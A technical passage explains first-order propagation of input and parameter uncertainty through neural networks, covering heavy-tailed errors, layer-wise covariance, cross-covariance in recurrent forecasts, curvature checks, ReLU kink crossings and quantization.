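χ_y(ω) ≈ exp(iωᵀf(x₀, θ₀)) × χ(J_xᵀω, J_θᵀω)

where the χ on the right belongs to the input and parameter errors together. The first factor places the distribution around the unperturbed output, and the second gives its shape. If all the errors are independent, the second factor is a product with one simple function for each error.

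If the errors are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, their characteristic function is χ(u) = exp(−½uᵀΣu). Substituting the Jacobians gives exp(−½ωᵀΣ_yω), the characteristic function of a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ_y. The linearised output is therefore Gaussian and fully described by its mean and covariance matrix.

A uniform error between −β and β has the characteristic function χ(u) = sin(βu)/(βu) and a variance of β²/3, which Diamzon and Venturi use for input errors. Replacing every Gaussian error in the running example with a uniform error of the same variance leaves the output variance at 0.15, but the first-order output error can no longer exceed 1.56 in magnitude, about four standard deviations. With Gaussian errors, it would exceed that limit in about six of every 100,000 draws. The difference is negligible for most purposes, but it could matter for a safety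 case that depends on very rare events.

### Errors with no variance

The law requires finite variances, which some distributions don't have. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Half of all draws fall within one scale parameter, γ, of the centre, but about 6 per cent fall more than 10γ away. The extreme draws are so large that the variance is infinite and even the mean is undefined. An estimate of the variance from samples never settles, because sooner or later a single draw outweighs all the earlier ones.

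Petersen and colleagues propagate the scale instead. Sums of independent Cauchy errors are again Cauchy, and their scales add directly, where Gaussian errors add in squares. An output with derivatives J₁, J₂, … with respect to inputs of scales γ₁, γ₂, … therefore has the scale

γ_y = |J₁|γ₁ + |J₂|γ₂ + …

The characteristic function leads to the same result. For a Cauchy error it is exp(−γ|u|), and multiplying such functions adds the exponents. The function has a corner at u = 0, so it lacks the second derivative there that a finite variance would require.

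With Cauchy errors of scale 0.1 in both inputs and exact weights, the output of the running example has a scale of 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. If 0.1 were instead the standard deviation of each input error, the output's standard deviation would be 0.28. The difference between the two figures grows with the number of inputs. Independent errors with a finite standard deviation partly cancel, but Cauchy errors do not, so the average of a hundred Cauchy readings is no more precise than one reading.

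The first-order model is also less reliable when errors have heavy tails. In the example, heavy-tailed input errors turn on the second hidden unit in about 6 per cent of draws, while Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically never do. The Cauchy formula gives a sensible scale for typical errors but may be inaccurate for extreme ones.

### Propagating layer by layer

Many programs don't compute the Jacobian of the whole network. They carry a covariance matrix forward from one layer to the next. Petersen and colleagues point out that for a linearised network with fixed weights the result is identical. If layer i has the Jacobian Jᵢ and there are l layers, then propagating one layer at a time gives

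Σ_y = J_l ⋯ J₂ J₁ Σ_x J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_lᵀ

By the chain rule, the product J_l ⋯ J₂ J₁ is the input Jacobian J_x, so the expression equals J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ.

Parameter errors fit into the same scheme if errors in different layers are uncorrelated. Let Sᵢ be the covariance matrix of the values that layer i passes on, with S₀ = Σ_x, and let Pᵢ be the covariance that errors in the layer's own weights and biases add to zᵢ. Then

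Sᵢ = Dᵢ(Wᵢ Sᵢ₋₁ Wᵢᵀ + Pᵢ)Dᵢ

In the running example, the input errors give each hidden unit a variance of 0.02 before the ReLU, and errors in its two weights and its bias add 0.0025 × (1² + 2² + 1²) = 0.015, for a total of 0.035. The ReLU passes this variance on for the first unit and removes it for the second. The output weight of 2 multiplies the variance by 4, giving 0.14, and the error in that weight adds 0.01, so the output variance is again 0.15.

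The two routes agree only if the program keeps the full matrix Sᵢ. That matrix has n² entries for a layer of n units, so many methods keep only the n variances on the diagonal. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) does this to carry uncertainty through the frozen layers of a pretrained network.

Dropping the covariances is harmless in the running example, where the errors of the two hidden units are uncorrelated, but it can give the wrong variance when errors are correlated. Suppose two active units both pass on the same input x, whose error has variance σ². If the next layer adds their outputs, the result is 2x, with variance 4σ². If it subtracts them, the result is always zero, with variance 0. Keeping only the variances gives 2σ² in both cases, because it treats the shared error as two independent errors.

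In deep networks, propagating only variances can make the computed output spread far too small. Petersen and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 ReLU units to classify iris flowers from four measurements, and estimated the true output spread from many random draws. For input errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, propagating full covariances gave output standard deviations between 99 and 101 per cent of the true value, while propagating only variances gave between 1 and 2 per cent.

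The network's shape helps explain the size of the gap. The errors in all 100 units of a layer come from four input errors, so many of them are correlated, and the next layer adds them up. For a sum over n units, the true variance can be up to n times the value calculated from variances alone. With 100 units, the calculated standard deviation can be too small by a factor of ten at a single layer, and these factors multiply from layer to layer. The gap may be smaller in networks with more inputs or narrower layers.

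JCGM (2011) defines a multistage model as one in which the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next. If a later calculation uses several of those outputs together, the guidance requires it to take their correlations into account. This applies to every hidden layer of a network, because the next layer uses its outputs together.

Speed is the main reason to ignore the advice. Petersen and colleagues timed one pass through a set of 32 × 32 colour images with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The pass took 10 seconds without uncertainty, 29 seconds with variances only and 251 seconds with full covariances.

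### Choosing the input covariance

The law assumes that Σ_x and Σ_θ are known. In JCGM's terms, a Type A evaluation calculates a variance from repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation derives it from other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification. The formula treats both kinds of variance the same way.

A Type A evaluation of a sensor might involve taking fifty readings of an unchanging scene and computing their covariance matrix. The matrix captures noise that varies between readings but not a constant offset, which would be the same in all fifty.

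A specification often gives only limits on the error. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.3 degrees and nothing more is known, a uniform distribution over that range gives a variance of 0.3²/3 = 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.17 degrees. Treating the limit as a standard deviation would make the variance three times too large.

A network's inputs are often derived from raw readings. Thompson and McCrory test their formulas on a network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries from electrical measurements, which are disturbed by temperature fluctuations. A circuit model condenses the measurements into 12 coefficients, and the network takes two of these as inputs. One earlier study used random sampling to propagate the temperature effects through the circuit model, and a later one built on it to describe the two inputs by a joint Gaussian distribution. If the network takes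 rescaled inputs, as this one does, Σ_x must be rescaled to match. For example, dividing an input by 10 divides its variance by 100.

Specifications rarely include correlations between inputs, although these can matter as much as the variances. If the two input errors in the running example were always equal, the input term would be 0.01 × (2 + 2)² = 0.16, twice the value for independent errors. If they were always equal in size and opposite in sign, the term would be zero.

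Some researchers tune Σ_x instead of measuring it. On eight standard prediction tasks, Petersen and colleagues tried a range of input variances and reported results for models whose intervals contained between 92.5 and 97.5 per cent of the validation data. On test data, the intervals contained 91 to 95 per cent on average, close to the 95 per cent target. Tuning is a reasonable way to build prediction intervals, but the tuned variance doesn't measure how noisy the inputs are, because it reflects every source of error, including noise in the quantity being predicted.

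### Choosing the parameter covariance

The simplest case is rounding, where a computer stores each weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ, so the error lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If we treat the error as uniform over that range, the formula β²/3 with β = Δ/2 gives a variance of Δ²/12. With 8 bits for weights between −1 and 1, Δ is about 0.008 and the standard deviation is about 0.002.

The formula assumes rounding to the nearest step. Always rounding down has the same variance but makes the stored weights too low by Δ/2 on average. In the running example with Δ = 0.1, this would lower the output by about 0.05 × (2 + 4 + 2 + 2) = 0.5, while the standard deviation due to rounding would be only 0.15.

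An engineer who still has the original weights can compute the rounding errors directly and run the original and rounded networks to get the exact difference in output, so no variance is needed. The variance Δ²/12 is more useful earlier, for deciding how many bits to use.

Errors from limited training data or from randomness in training are harder to quantify. Adams and Venturi list several ways to approximate the Bayesian distribution of the weights, and note that their analysis does not depend on the method used.

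The paper chooses to estimate the weight covariance matrix from snapshots of the weights during training. A hundred snapshots can show variation in at most 99 independent directions, but even the small network has 183 parameters and therefore 183 directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the remaining directions, so the law treats the weights as perfectly known there.

Networks trained from different random starts can have very different weights even if their outputs agree, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, can change θ a lot without changing the function. Applying the law to the weight covariance across such networks would therefore give a large output variance that doesn't exist.

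For large networks, the full matrix Σ_θ is also too big to store, because with 25 million parameters it would have 6 × 10¹⁴ entries. A common simplification is to keep only the variances, which risks losing correlations, just as it does when applied at each layer.

Han and colleagues simplify further by setting every parameter variance to 1, though they also allow for measured variances. Unit variances are adequate for comparing parameters, but they do not give an estimate of output error. In the running example they would give a parameter term of 28, or a standard deviation of 5.3 for an output of 4.

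A data sheet that gives the error of the weights as 0.05 can be ambiguous. If 0.05 is an absolute standard deviation, the parameter term is 0.07, as above. If it means 5 per cent of each weight and bias, the term is 0.10, because the output weight v₁ is 2 and its error doubles.

Simulation does not reveal a bad choice of Σ_x or Σ_θ. A Monte Carlo reference runs the full network, but it draws the inputs and weights from distributions with the same covariance matrices that go into the law. If both matrices are four times too small, the law and the simulation can agree on an output variance that is about four times too small. Detecting the mistake requires data on the actual errors, such as repeated measurements of the same object or outputs from several copies of the same hardware.

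## When input and parameter errors are correlated

If input errors and parameter errors are correlated, the covariance law keeps its two cross terms:

Σ_y ≈ J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ + J_x Σ_xθ J_θᵀ + J_θ Σ_θx J_xᵀ

The cross terms increase the variance of an output if input and parameter errors tend to push the output in the same direction, and reduce the variance if they tend to push it in opposite directions.

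### Limits on the cross terms

For a single output, let a be the standard deviation of the input part J_x δx, b that of the parameter part J_θ δθ, and ρ the correlation between the two parts. The four-term law then becomes

σ_y² ≈ a² + b² + 2ρab

Since ρ lies between −1 and 1, the output's standard deviation lies between |a − b| and a + b, whereas the two-term law gives √(a² + b²). If a and b are equal, the true variance can be anywhere from zero to twice the two-term value.

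Because 2ab is never more than a² + b², the relative error in the variance is at most |ρ|. A correlation of 0.1 therefore changes the variance by at most 10 per cent. The error is also small when one source dominates. If b is a tenth of a, even perfect correlation changes the variance by only about 20 per cent.

The running example is close to the worst case, because its two variances, 0.08 and 0.07, are nearly equal. The two-term law gives a standard deviation of 0.39, but correlated errors could produce a value anywhere from 0.02 to 0.55.

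Here ρ is the correlation between two combined effects, and it can be large even if the individual errors are only weakly correlated. In the running example, reaching the upper limit requires each input error to have a correlation of only 0.53 with the error in w₁₂ and 0.27 with the errors in the other three active parameters. With more errors, these correlations can be smaller. For 100 inputs and 10,000 parameters that contribute equally, pairwise correlations of 0.001 are enough to reach the limit if their signs line up. An engineer checking the errors pair by pair could easily dismiss correlations that small.

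If the cross-covariance is unknown, an upper bound is still available. For any positive number t,

Σ_y ⪯ (1 + t) J_x Σ_x J_xᵀ + (1 + 1/t) J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ

where ⪯ means that the right-hand side gives at least as large a variance for every output and every weighted sum of outputs. Setting t = 1 simply doubles the two-term law. For a single output, t = b/a gives the tightest bound, (a + b)².

Bounds of this type come from work on combining estimates from several sensors. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing* (2010) explains that because an unknown cross-covariance could have either sign, a safe joint covariance matrix has zeros in the cross blocks and enlarged diagonal blocks. The resulting bounds are pessimistic, as *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) acknowledges.

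### Errors with a shared cause

When a network processes one input at a time, its weights are fixed before the input arrives, so fresh sensor noise cannot be correlated with the weight errors unless something affects both.

A shared calibration error does. Suppose that a quantity y is exactly twice the temperature T, and engineers train a one-weight network, y = wx + c, on readings from a thermometer with an unknown constant offset e. The readings are x = T + e, so training gives w = 2 and c = −2e. Compared with the correct parameters, the bias c is wrong by −2e. If the engineers go on using the same thermometer, every new input is wrong by e, and the output is

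2(T + e) − 2e = 2T

The two errors cancel exactly. If the offset has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, each part has a standard deviation of 0.6. The two-term law gives a combined standard deviation of 0.85, but the true value is zero. If the engineers replace the thermometer with another of the same type, the two offsets are independent, so 0.85 is correct and the network is less accurate, even if the new thermometer is as good as the old one.

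### A network fed its own output

Correlation is hardest to avoid in forecasting. A forecasting network often predicts a system's state one step ahead, then takes its own prediction as the next input:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, θ)

The same weights act at every step. If a weight error makes the first prediction too high, the second step starts from an input that is too high and applies the same faulty weight. After one step, the error in the state depends on the errors in the weights.

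Adams and Venturi follow this dependence with two recursions. Let Σ_t be the covariance matrix of the state at step t, and K_t = E[δx_t δθᵀ] its cross-covariance with the parameters. With both Jacobians evaluated at the mean state of step t,

Σ_{t+1} ≈ J_x Σ_t J_xᵀ + J_θ Σ_θ J_θᵀ + J_x K_t J_θᵀ + J_θ K_tᵀ J_xᵀ

K_{t+1} ≈ J_x K_t + J_θ Σ_θ

The first line is the four-term law. The second comes from multiplying the first-order model, δx_{t+1} ≈ J_x δx_t + J_θ δθ, by δθᵀ and averaging. Σ_θ has no recursion because the weights are fixed during the forecast. Even if the initial state is uncorrelated with the weights (K₀ = 0), K₁ = J_θ Σ_θ is generally not zero.

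The simplest example is x_{t+1} = θx_t, which has one weight and no activation function. Suppose x₀ = 1 is known exactly and θ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean state stays at 1, so the derivatives of x_{t+1} with respect to x_t and θ both equal 1 at every step. The cross-covariance grows by 0.0001 per step, and the variance of the state grows by 0.0001 times 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first t odd numbers add up to t², so the standard deviation after t steps is 0.01t. If the cross-covariance is left out, the variance grows by only 0.0001 per step and the standard deviation is 0.01√t.

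| Step | Cross-covariance | Standard deviation, full recursion | Standard deviation, cross-covariance dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.100 | 0.032 |

The exact state after ten steps is θ¹⁰, which has a standard deviation of 0.1006 if θ is Gaussian, so the full recursion is nearly right. Dropping the cross-covariance makes the variance ten times too small. The limit of a factor of two still holds, because it applies to a single use of the law. Removing the cross terms at the tenth step alone would reduce the variance only from 0.0100 to 0.0082. The rest of the gap comes from removing them at earlier steps too, which makes the variance entering the tenth step too small.

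The cross-covariance arises only because the calculation proceeds step by step. If we treat the ten-step forecast as a single function of x₀ and θ, its derivative with respect to θ is 10, and the two-term law gives 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 directly. For a network, this means backpropagating through all the steps at once. The only sources of error are then the initial state and the weights, so the two-term law applies if their errors are uncorrelated at the start.

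### Redrawing the weights at every step

Dropping the cross-covariance means assuming that the network gets new weight errors at each step. This assumption is reasonable for analogue hardware whose noise changes on every run, but wrong for rounded weights or errors left over from training.

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, compared the two cases in small systems, with 20,000 simulated trajectories. Their main interest was Gaussian processes, which describe an unknown function by a probability distribution over functions, and which raise the same problem. One of the systems was

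x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + θ + noise

with θ either fixed for the whole trajectory or redrawn at each step. The fixed version spread out much more. In the long run, a fixed θ shifts the state by 20θ, while redrawn values largely average out and contribute a standard deviation of only 3.2 times that of θ.

Redrawing can also overstate the spread. If the coefficient were −0.95 instead of 0.95, a fixed θ would shift the state by only 0.51θ, because each step would reverse most of the previous error. Redrawing would still give a spread of 3.2 standard deviations of θ, about six times too large. The safe bound, which adds standard deviations at every step, would give 20 standard deviations, nearly forty times too large.

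Hewing and colleagues also proposed a linearised method that keeps the correlations between steps. It was almost perfect when θ was an offset, but it made significant errors when θ was an uncertain gain, as in x_{t+1} = (0.95 + θ)x_t + noise. The derivative with respect to θ is then the mean state, which shrinks towards zero, so the linearised method eventually gives θ no effect. In reality, the noise keeps the state away from zero, and θ multiplies that state. The first-order model discards this input–weight product, and keeping the cross-covariance does not restore it.

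Many published methods implicitly made the independence assumption, and Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, describe the assumption as an error in earlier work on Gaussian processes. A well-known example is PILCO, which learns to control a physical system from a small number of trials. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, point out that PILCO underestimates the uncertainty of later states because of this assumption. They replaced its Gaussian process with a neural network, drew several sets of weights, and kept each set for a whole simulated trial. Their controller achieved a 25 per cent lower cost than PILCO's when swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart.

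The correlation may have contributed little to that improvement. After every step, the algorithm fits one Gaussian to all the simulated states and draws new states from it. Each set of weights then continues from a state that it did not produce, which again breaks the link between states and weights.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) trained five networks on resampled data, then used them to simulate trajectories in two ways, either keeping one network for the whole trajectory or choosing one at random at each step. Across four simulated control tasks, the choice between these methods made only minor differences to rewards and mattered less than the type of model. The controller replanned after every action, which probably made errors in the long-range forecast less harmful. Because the comparison measured rewards, it does not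 show which method gives the more accurate variance.

The same choice affects the Monte Carlo reference. A simulation that redraws the weights at each step agrees with the recursion that drops the cross-covariance, and both are wrong if the weight errors are fixed. *SJEPA* (2026), which learns equations of motion from data, therefore keeps one sampled model for each simulated trajectory and redraws only the noise that changes from step to step.

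### Two chaotic systems

Adams and Venturi tested their recursions on networks that forecast chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. One was Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that was originally a simplified model of atmospheric convection. Another was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a quantity that varies along a line. Adams and Venturi represented this quantity by its values at 200 points.

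The weight errors were estimated from how much the weights fluctuated over 30 epochs late in training. The resulting standard deviations were tiny, so they were multiplied by 100 for Lorenz-63 and by 5 for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky so that weight errors would matter alongside errors in the initial state.

| | Lorenz-63 | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 3 | 200 |
| Network parameters | about 9,000 | about 300,000 |
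| Time per step | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation, initial state | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation, weights as estimated | 0.00000128 | 0.0000294 |
| Standard deviation, weights as used | 0.000128 | 0.000147 |

The variance scaling factors are 10,000 and 25. The experiments therefore test how well the method propagates a given uncertainty, not how uncertain these networks' forecasts really are. With the original estimates, the weight errors might have contributed so little that dropping the cross-covariance would have made no visible difference.

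On Lorenz-63, the plain recursion failed even with the cross-covariance included. It overestimated the variance from the start and became unstable at about t = 2, or 200 steps. A chaotic system amplifies small errors exponentially while its states stay within a bounded region, but a linear approximation reproduces only the exponential growth.

Their remedy, resampled moment propagation, restarts the approximation before it goes too far:

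1. Draw a set of possible initial states, called particles, and treat each as exactly known.
2. Move each particle through the network with the mean weights, and use the recursions to update its own covariance and cross-covariance.
3. After a fixed number of steps, draw a new position for each particle from its Gaussian, set its covariance and cross-covariance to zero, and continue.

With 1,000 particles and resampling every 20 steps, the method closely followed the mean and spread of 3,000 Monte Carlo runs up to about t = 5.1, the time by which a small initial error grows a hundredfold. Resampling every 10 to 50 steps worked about equally well, and so did using 100 particles.

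How the new positions are drawn matters if resampling is frequent. Taking one draw from each particle's Gaussian preserves every particle's lineage. The alternative is to pool many draws from all the particles and choose the new set at random from the pool. With large numbers of particles and draws, this eliminates about 37 per cent of the lineages each time, and repeating it often can make the cloud of particles collapse.

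Resampling introduces its own error, because setting the cross-covariance to zero discards the correlation built up so far. In the example x_{t+1} = θx_t, resetting after five steps gives a standard deviation of about 0.071 after ten steps. Resetting after every step gives 0.032, the same as omitting the cross-covariance. By the same arithmetic, resetting every 20 steps over 500 steps would give a fifth of the correct standard deviation.

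Lorenz-63 shows no such shortfall. One likely reason is that the effect of a fixed weight error changes direction as the state moves, so separate stretches of the forecast contribute almost as if they were independent. Errors in the initial state also contribute, and resampling leaves them intact. A slowly drifting system, where a weight error keeps acting in the same direction, would be a harder test, but both the paper's test systems are chaotic.

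For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, the method used 100 particles and resampled every ten steps. It tracked the mean accurately and captured the early growth of the variance over 500 steps, about a quarter of the time a small error takes to grow a hundredfold. The run took about 13 hours, while Lorenz-63 took two minutes with the same number of particles and steps.

Memory was the main difficulty. Each particle's cross-covariance has 200 × 300,000 entries, and all 100 together take up 48 gigabytes. Adams and Venturi found that leaving out the cross-covariance substantially underestimated the variance, as did resampling at every step, but they give no figure for the shortfall. With one draw per particle, the particles never interact, so a program could process them one at a time and store about half a gigabyte, though it could not then run them in parallel. Even this would not be enough for much larger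 networks, since with 25 million parameters a single particle's cross-covariance would need 40 gigabytes.

### The claim that cross terms are small

Han and colleagues say in an appendix that the cross terms are empirically "small or vanish in expectation". The paper contains no measurement to support the claim that they are small. Its experiments measure classification accuracy on five image datasets, the effect of removing parts of the method, and the amount of computation required. Good accuracy is not indirect evidence for the claim either, because the training method uses squared gradients and never computes an output variance.

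The claim that the cross terms vanish on average means different things depending on what the average is taken over. If it is taken over the errors, the claim only restates the assumption that the input and parameter errors are uncorrelated. If it is taken over many images, positive cross terms for some images may cancel negative ones for others, but the variance calculated for each image can still be wrong.

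The cross terms should still be small in the setting that Han and colleagues study. Their network classifies each image in a single pass, and noise in a new photograph does not affect weights that are already fixed. Noise in a training image does affect the weights, but usually not by much when there are thousands of images, as in one of their collections, which has 9,991. But an error common to all the images, such as a camera's colour cast, can affect the weights in the same way as the thermometer's offset, and adding more images from the same camera does not reduce it.

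The claim is least plausible for networks that take their own output as input, where the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky experiment directly contradicts it. For single-pass networks, an engineer could test it without estimating all of Σ_xθ by simulating the suspected shared error many times, retraining the network each time, and recording J_x δx and J_θ δθ for the output of interest. If the correlation between these two quantities is ρ, the relative error in the two-term law's variance is at most |ρ|.

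## When the linear approximation is accurate

The covariance law is exact for a linear function, so its accuracy for a network depends on how closely the network follows its linear approximation over the range of the input and weight errors. Smooth activation functions change the output's slope gradually, and ReLUs change it abruptly at their kinks. Even without activation functions, the network departs from the approximation because its output contains products of errors, such as an input error times a weight error.

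### Curvature in smooth networks

Take a smooth network with a single output, and stack the input and parameter errors in one vector δ. Let J be the row of first derivatives (J_x and J_θ side by side) and Σ the joint covariance matrix of all the errors. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to every pair of entries in δ. To second order,

δy ≈ Jδ + ½ δᵀHδ

For Gaussian errors with mean zero, this gives

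E[δy] ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

Var(y) ≈ JΣJᵀ + ½ tr((HΣ)²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. JΣJᵀ is the covariance law in compact form, including any cross terms. The mean shift follows from the fact that the average of δᵢδⱼ is Σᵢⱼ. The linear and quadratic parts are uncorrelated because their product contains three errors, and such products average zero for Gaussian errors. The added variance involves averages of four errors, so it depends on the Gaussian assumption, which the covariance law does not.

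The 2008 text of the GUM adds higher-order terms to the uncertainty of a strongly curved formula but does not correct the result itself for the mean shift. A July 2025 JCGM committee draft would require higher-order terms in the result as well. In explaining the change, JCGM says the correction removes a disagreement with the Monte Carlo mean, as long as terms beyond the second order are negligible.

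Dividing the added variance by the first-order variance gives a simple check:

κ = ½ tr((HΣ)²) / (JΣJᵀ)

If κ is 0.02, curvature raises the variance by about 2 per cent and the standard deviation by about 1 per cent. Halving all the errors divides κ by four.

The mean shift needs to be compared separately with the predicted standard deviation, because it can be large even when κ is small. Suppose the output is the sum of xᵢ + 0.1xᵢ² over 100 inputs, each with mean zero and an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The first-order variance is 100 and curvature adds only 2, so κ is 0.02. But each input raises the mean by 0.1, so the mean output is 10, one standard deviation above the first-order prediction of zero. The shift is this large because the increases from all 100 inputs add up, while their independent errors partly cancel.

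A small κ does not guarantee an accurate variance either. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the counterexample y = sin(x), with a Gaussian input of mean zero and standard deviation σ. The second derivative of the sine is zero at the mean, so κ is zero for every σ. However, the law gives a variance of σ², which grows without limit, while the true variance is (1 − exp(−2σ²))/2 and never exceeds ½.

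The result changes with the mean input. For σ = 0.5:

| Mean input | Variance from the law | Added by second-order term | κ | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| π/2 | 0 | 0.031 | infinite | 0.024 |

At zero the law overestimates the variance by 27 per cent, although κ is zero. At 1 it is within 3 per cent, although κ is 0.30. Third derivatives explain both results. For a function f of one variable, they contribute f′f‴σ⁴ to the variance, which is of the same order as the second-order contribution, ½(f″)²σ⁴. At zero the third-derivative contribution is −0.0625, which accounts for most of the law's error. At 1 it is −0.018 and nearly cancels the second-order contribution of 0.022. At π/2 the sine peaks and its slope is zero, so the law gives a variance of zero. A large κ is therefore a reason to investigate further, but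 it does not estimate the error.

The linear approximation becomes more accurate as input errors shrink. Kuang and Lin measure how far a Gaussian approximation is from the true output distribution by the largest possible difference between the averages of a smooth test function under the two. If every input error shrinks by a factor of 10, this difference generally shrinks by a factor of 100 for the linearised Gaussian and by a factor of 10,000 for a Gaussian with the exact mean and covariance. The linearised Gaussian's main fault is that it omits the shift in the output mean. The proof requires bounded derivatives up to the fourth order, which rules out ReLUs.

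For a large network the Hessian H is too big to store, but two runs of the network for each randomly drawn error vector δ can replace it. One run uses δ and the other uses −δ. Averaging the two outputs and subtracting the unperturbed output cancels the linear parts and leaves approximately ½δᵀHδ. Over many draws, the mean of this quantity estimates the mean shift and its variance estimates the added variance.

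### The product of input and weight errors

The simplest network with both kinds of error is y = wx. With errors in both factors, the output is

(w + δw)(x + δx) = wx + w δx + x δw + δw δx

If the errors are independent and have mean zero, the last three terms are uncorrelated and their variances add:

Var(y) = w²σ_x² + x²σ_w² + σ_x²σ_w²

This formula is exact for any error distributions with finite variances. The covariance law drops the last term. With w = 3, x = 2 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the law gives 13 instead of 14. With w = x = 0, it gives 0 instead of 1, because both derivatives are zero there.

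What matters is the size of each error relative to the factor it belongs to. Let u = σ_w/|w| and v = σ_x/|x|. The dropped term divided by the first-order variance is

u²v² / (u² + v²)

which is less than either u² or v². If both relative errors are 10 per cent, the law misses only 0.5 per cent of the first-order variance. If the weight is known to within 1 per cent, the miss is at most 0.01 per cent, however noisy the input. For a layer that adds up many such products with independent errors, the same formula holds with root-mean-square weights and inputs in place of |w| and |x|.

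As the running example showed, this product makes the joint expansion inexact even when the activation pattern stays the same. Adams and Venturi call the joint expansion exact in their introduction, but they correctly limit the claim to changes in the input in their conclusion.

The misstatement probably has little effect on the paper's Lorenz-63 results, where weight errors had a standard deviation of 0.000128. If a typical weight is around 0.1, u is about 0.001, and the input–weight product adds at most about two millionths to the variance in a single step.

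Rounding can produce much larger relative errors. In *Low-bit Quantization of Neural Networks for Efficient Inference*, Choukroun, Kravchik and colleagues (2019) store both the weights and the values passed between layers as four-bit integers. They expand the product of the two rounded quantities as above and neglect the term that contains both rounding errors.

The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the number of bits used for the weights and inputs. Suppose the largest weight in a group is ten times the root-mean-square weight, and the same ratio holds for the layer's inputs. With eight bits, each relative error is about 2 per cent, and the neglected term is about 0.03 per cent of the first-order variance. With four bits, the relative errors are about 41 per cent and the neglected term is about 8 per cent. If the largest weight is thirty times the typical one, most four-bit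 weights round to zero, and their relative error approaches 100 per cent. Choukroun and colleagues found that using one scale for all of a layer's weights reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 76 to 0.2 per cent. Giving each convolution kernel its own scale raised it to 62 per cent.

The case w = x = 0 arises in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA leaves a trained weight matrix unchanged and adds the product UV of two thin matrices. Bayesian versions usually begin by assuming that every entry of U and V is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The derivative of UV with respect to either factor is the other factor, which is zero at the mean. Linearised propagation of the uncertainty in U and V therefore gives an output variance of zero.

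*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) avoids the problem by expanding in the entries of UV instead. Each entry is a sum of K products, where K is the number of columns in U, and has variance Kσ⁴. With K = 8 and σ = 0.1, the variance is 0.0008 and the standard deviation is 0.028. The entries are uncorrelated with each other, so the output variance is approximately Kσ⁴ times the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to them. An engineer can often make the linear approximation more accurate by choosing variables in which the network is closer to linear.

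### Units that cross their kinks

A ReLU network with exact weights has no curvature except at its kinks, so κ is zero even if a unit is about to cross. A better check for each unit is its distance from the kink in standard deviations:

dᵢ = |zᵢ| / σᵢ

Here zᵢ is the value entering unit i at the operating point and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The layer-by-layer calculation already produces σᵢ² as a diagonal entry of WᵢSᵢ₋₁Wᵢᵀ + Pᵢ. If the value is Gaussian, it crosses the unit's kink with probability Φ(−dᵢ).

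A crossing does not necessarily cause a large error, because the ReLU has no jump. Diamzon and Venturi give the exact error for a unit whose incoming value moves from h to h + s:

(φ′(h + s) − φ′(h)) × (h + s)

The first factor is the change in slope, and the second measures how far the value has gone past the kink. If the value goes only slightly past, the error is small.

Thompson and McCrory's formulas give the resulting variance. The table shows this variance as a fraction of σᵢ², so the linear prediction is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off.

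| Distance from kink, dᵢ | Probability of crossing | Exact variance, unit on | Exact variance, unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.998 | 0.0002 |

When a single unit's mean pre-activation is more than two standard deviations from the kink, the error in its output variance is at most about 4 per cent of σᵢ². Closer to the kink, linearisation overstates the variance of units that are on and understates the variance of units that are off.

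In the running example, the values entering the two hidden units are 2 and −1. If the input standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the parameter errors stay at 0.05, the value entering each unit has a variance of 0.25 × 2 + 0.015 = 0.515 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The second unit is then 1.4 standard deviations from its kink and switches on in about 8 per cent of draws. The first unit is 2.8 away and switches off in about 0.3 per cent.

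The law gives an output variance of 2.07, of which 2.00 comes from the inputs and 0.07 from the parameters. The true variance is about 2.20. Almost all of the difference comes from the second unit, which contributes nothing to the law's estimate because its slope is zero at the operating point. When that unit switches on, its output weight of 3 magnifies the effect. The mean output also rises from 4 to 4.08.

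With an input standard deviation of 1, the second unit switches on in 24 per cent of draws. The law predicts a variance of 8.07, but the true variance is about 9.2. The second unit, which is off at the mean input, adds 2.2 to the variance, while the first contributes about 1.0 less than predicted, so the two errors partly cancel. The errors in the mean do not cancel, because a ReLU's average output is never below its output at the average input and the output weights are positive. Both units therefore raise the mean, which reaches 4.7.

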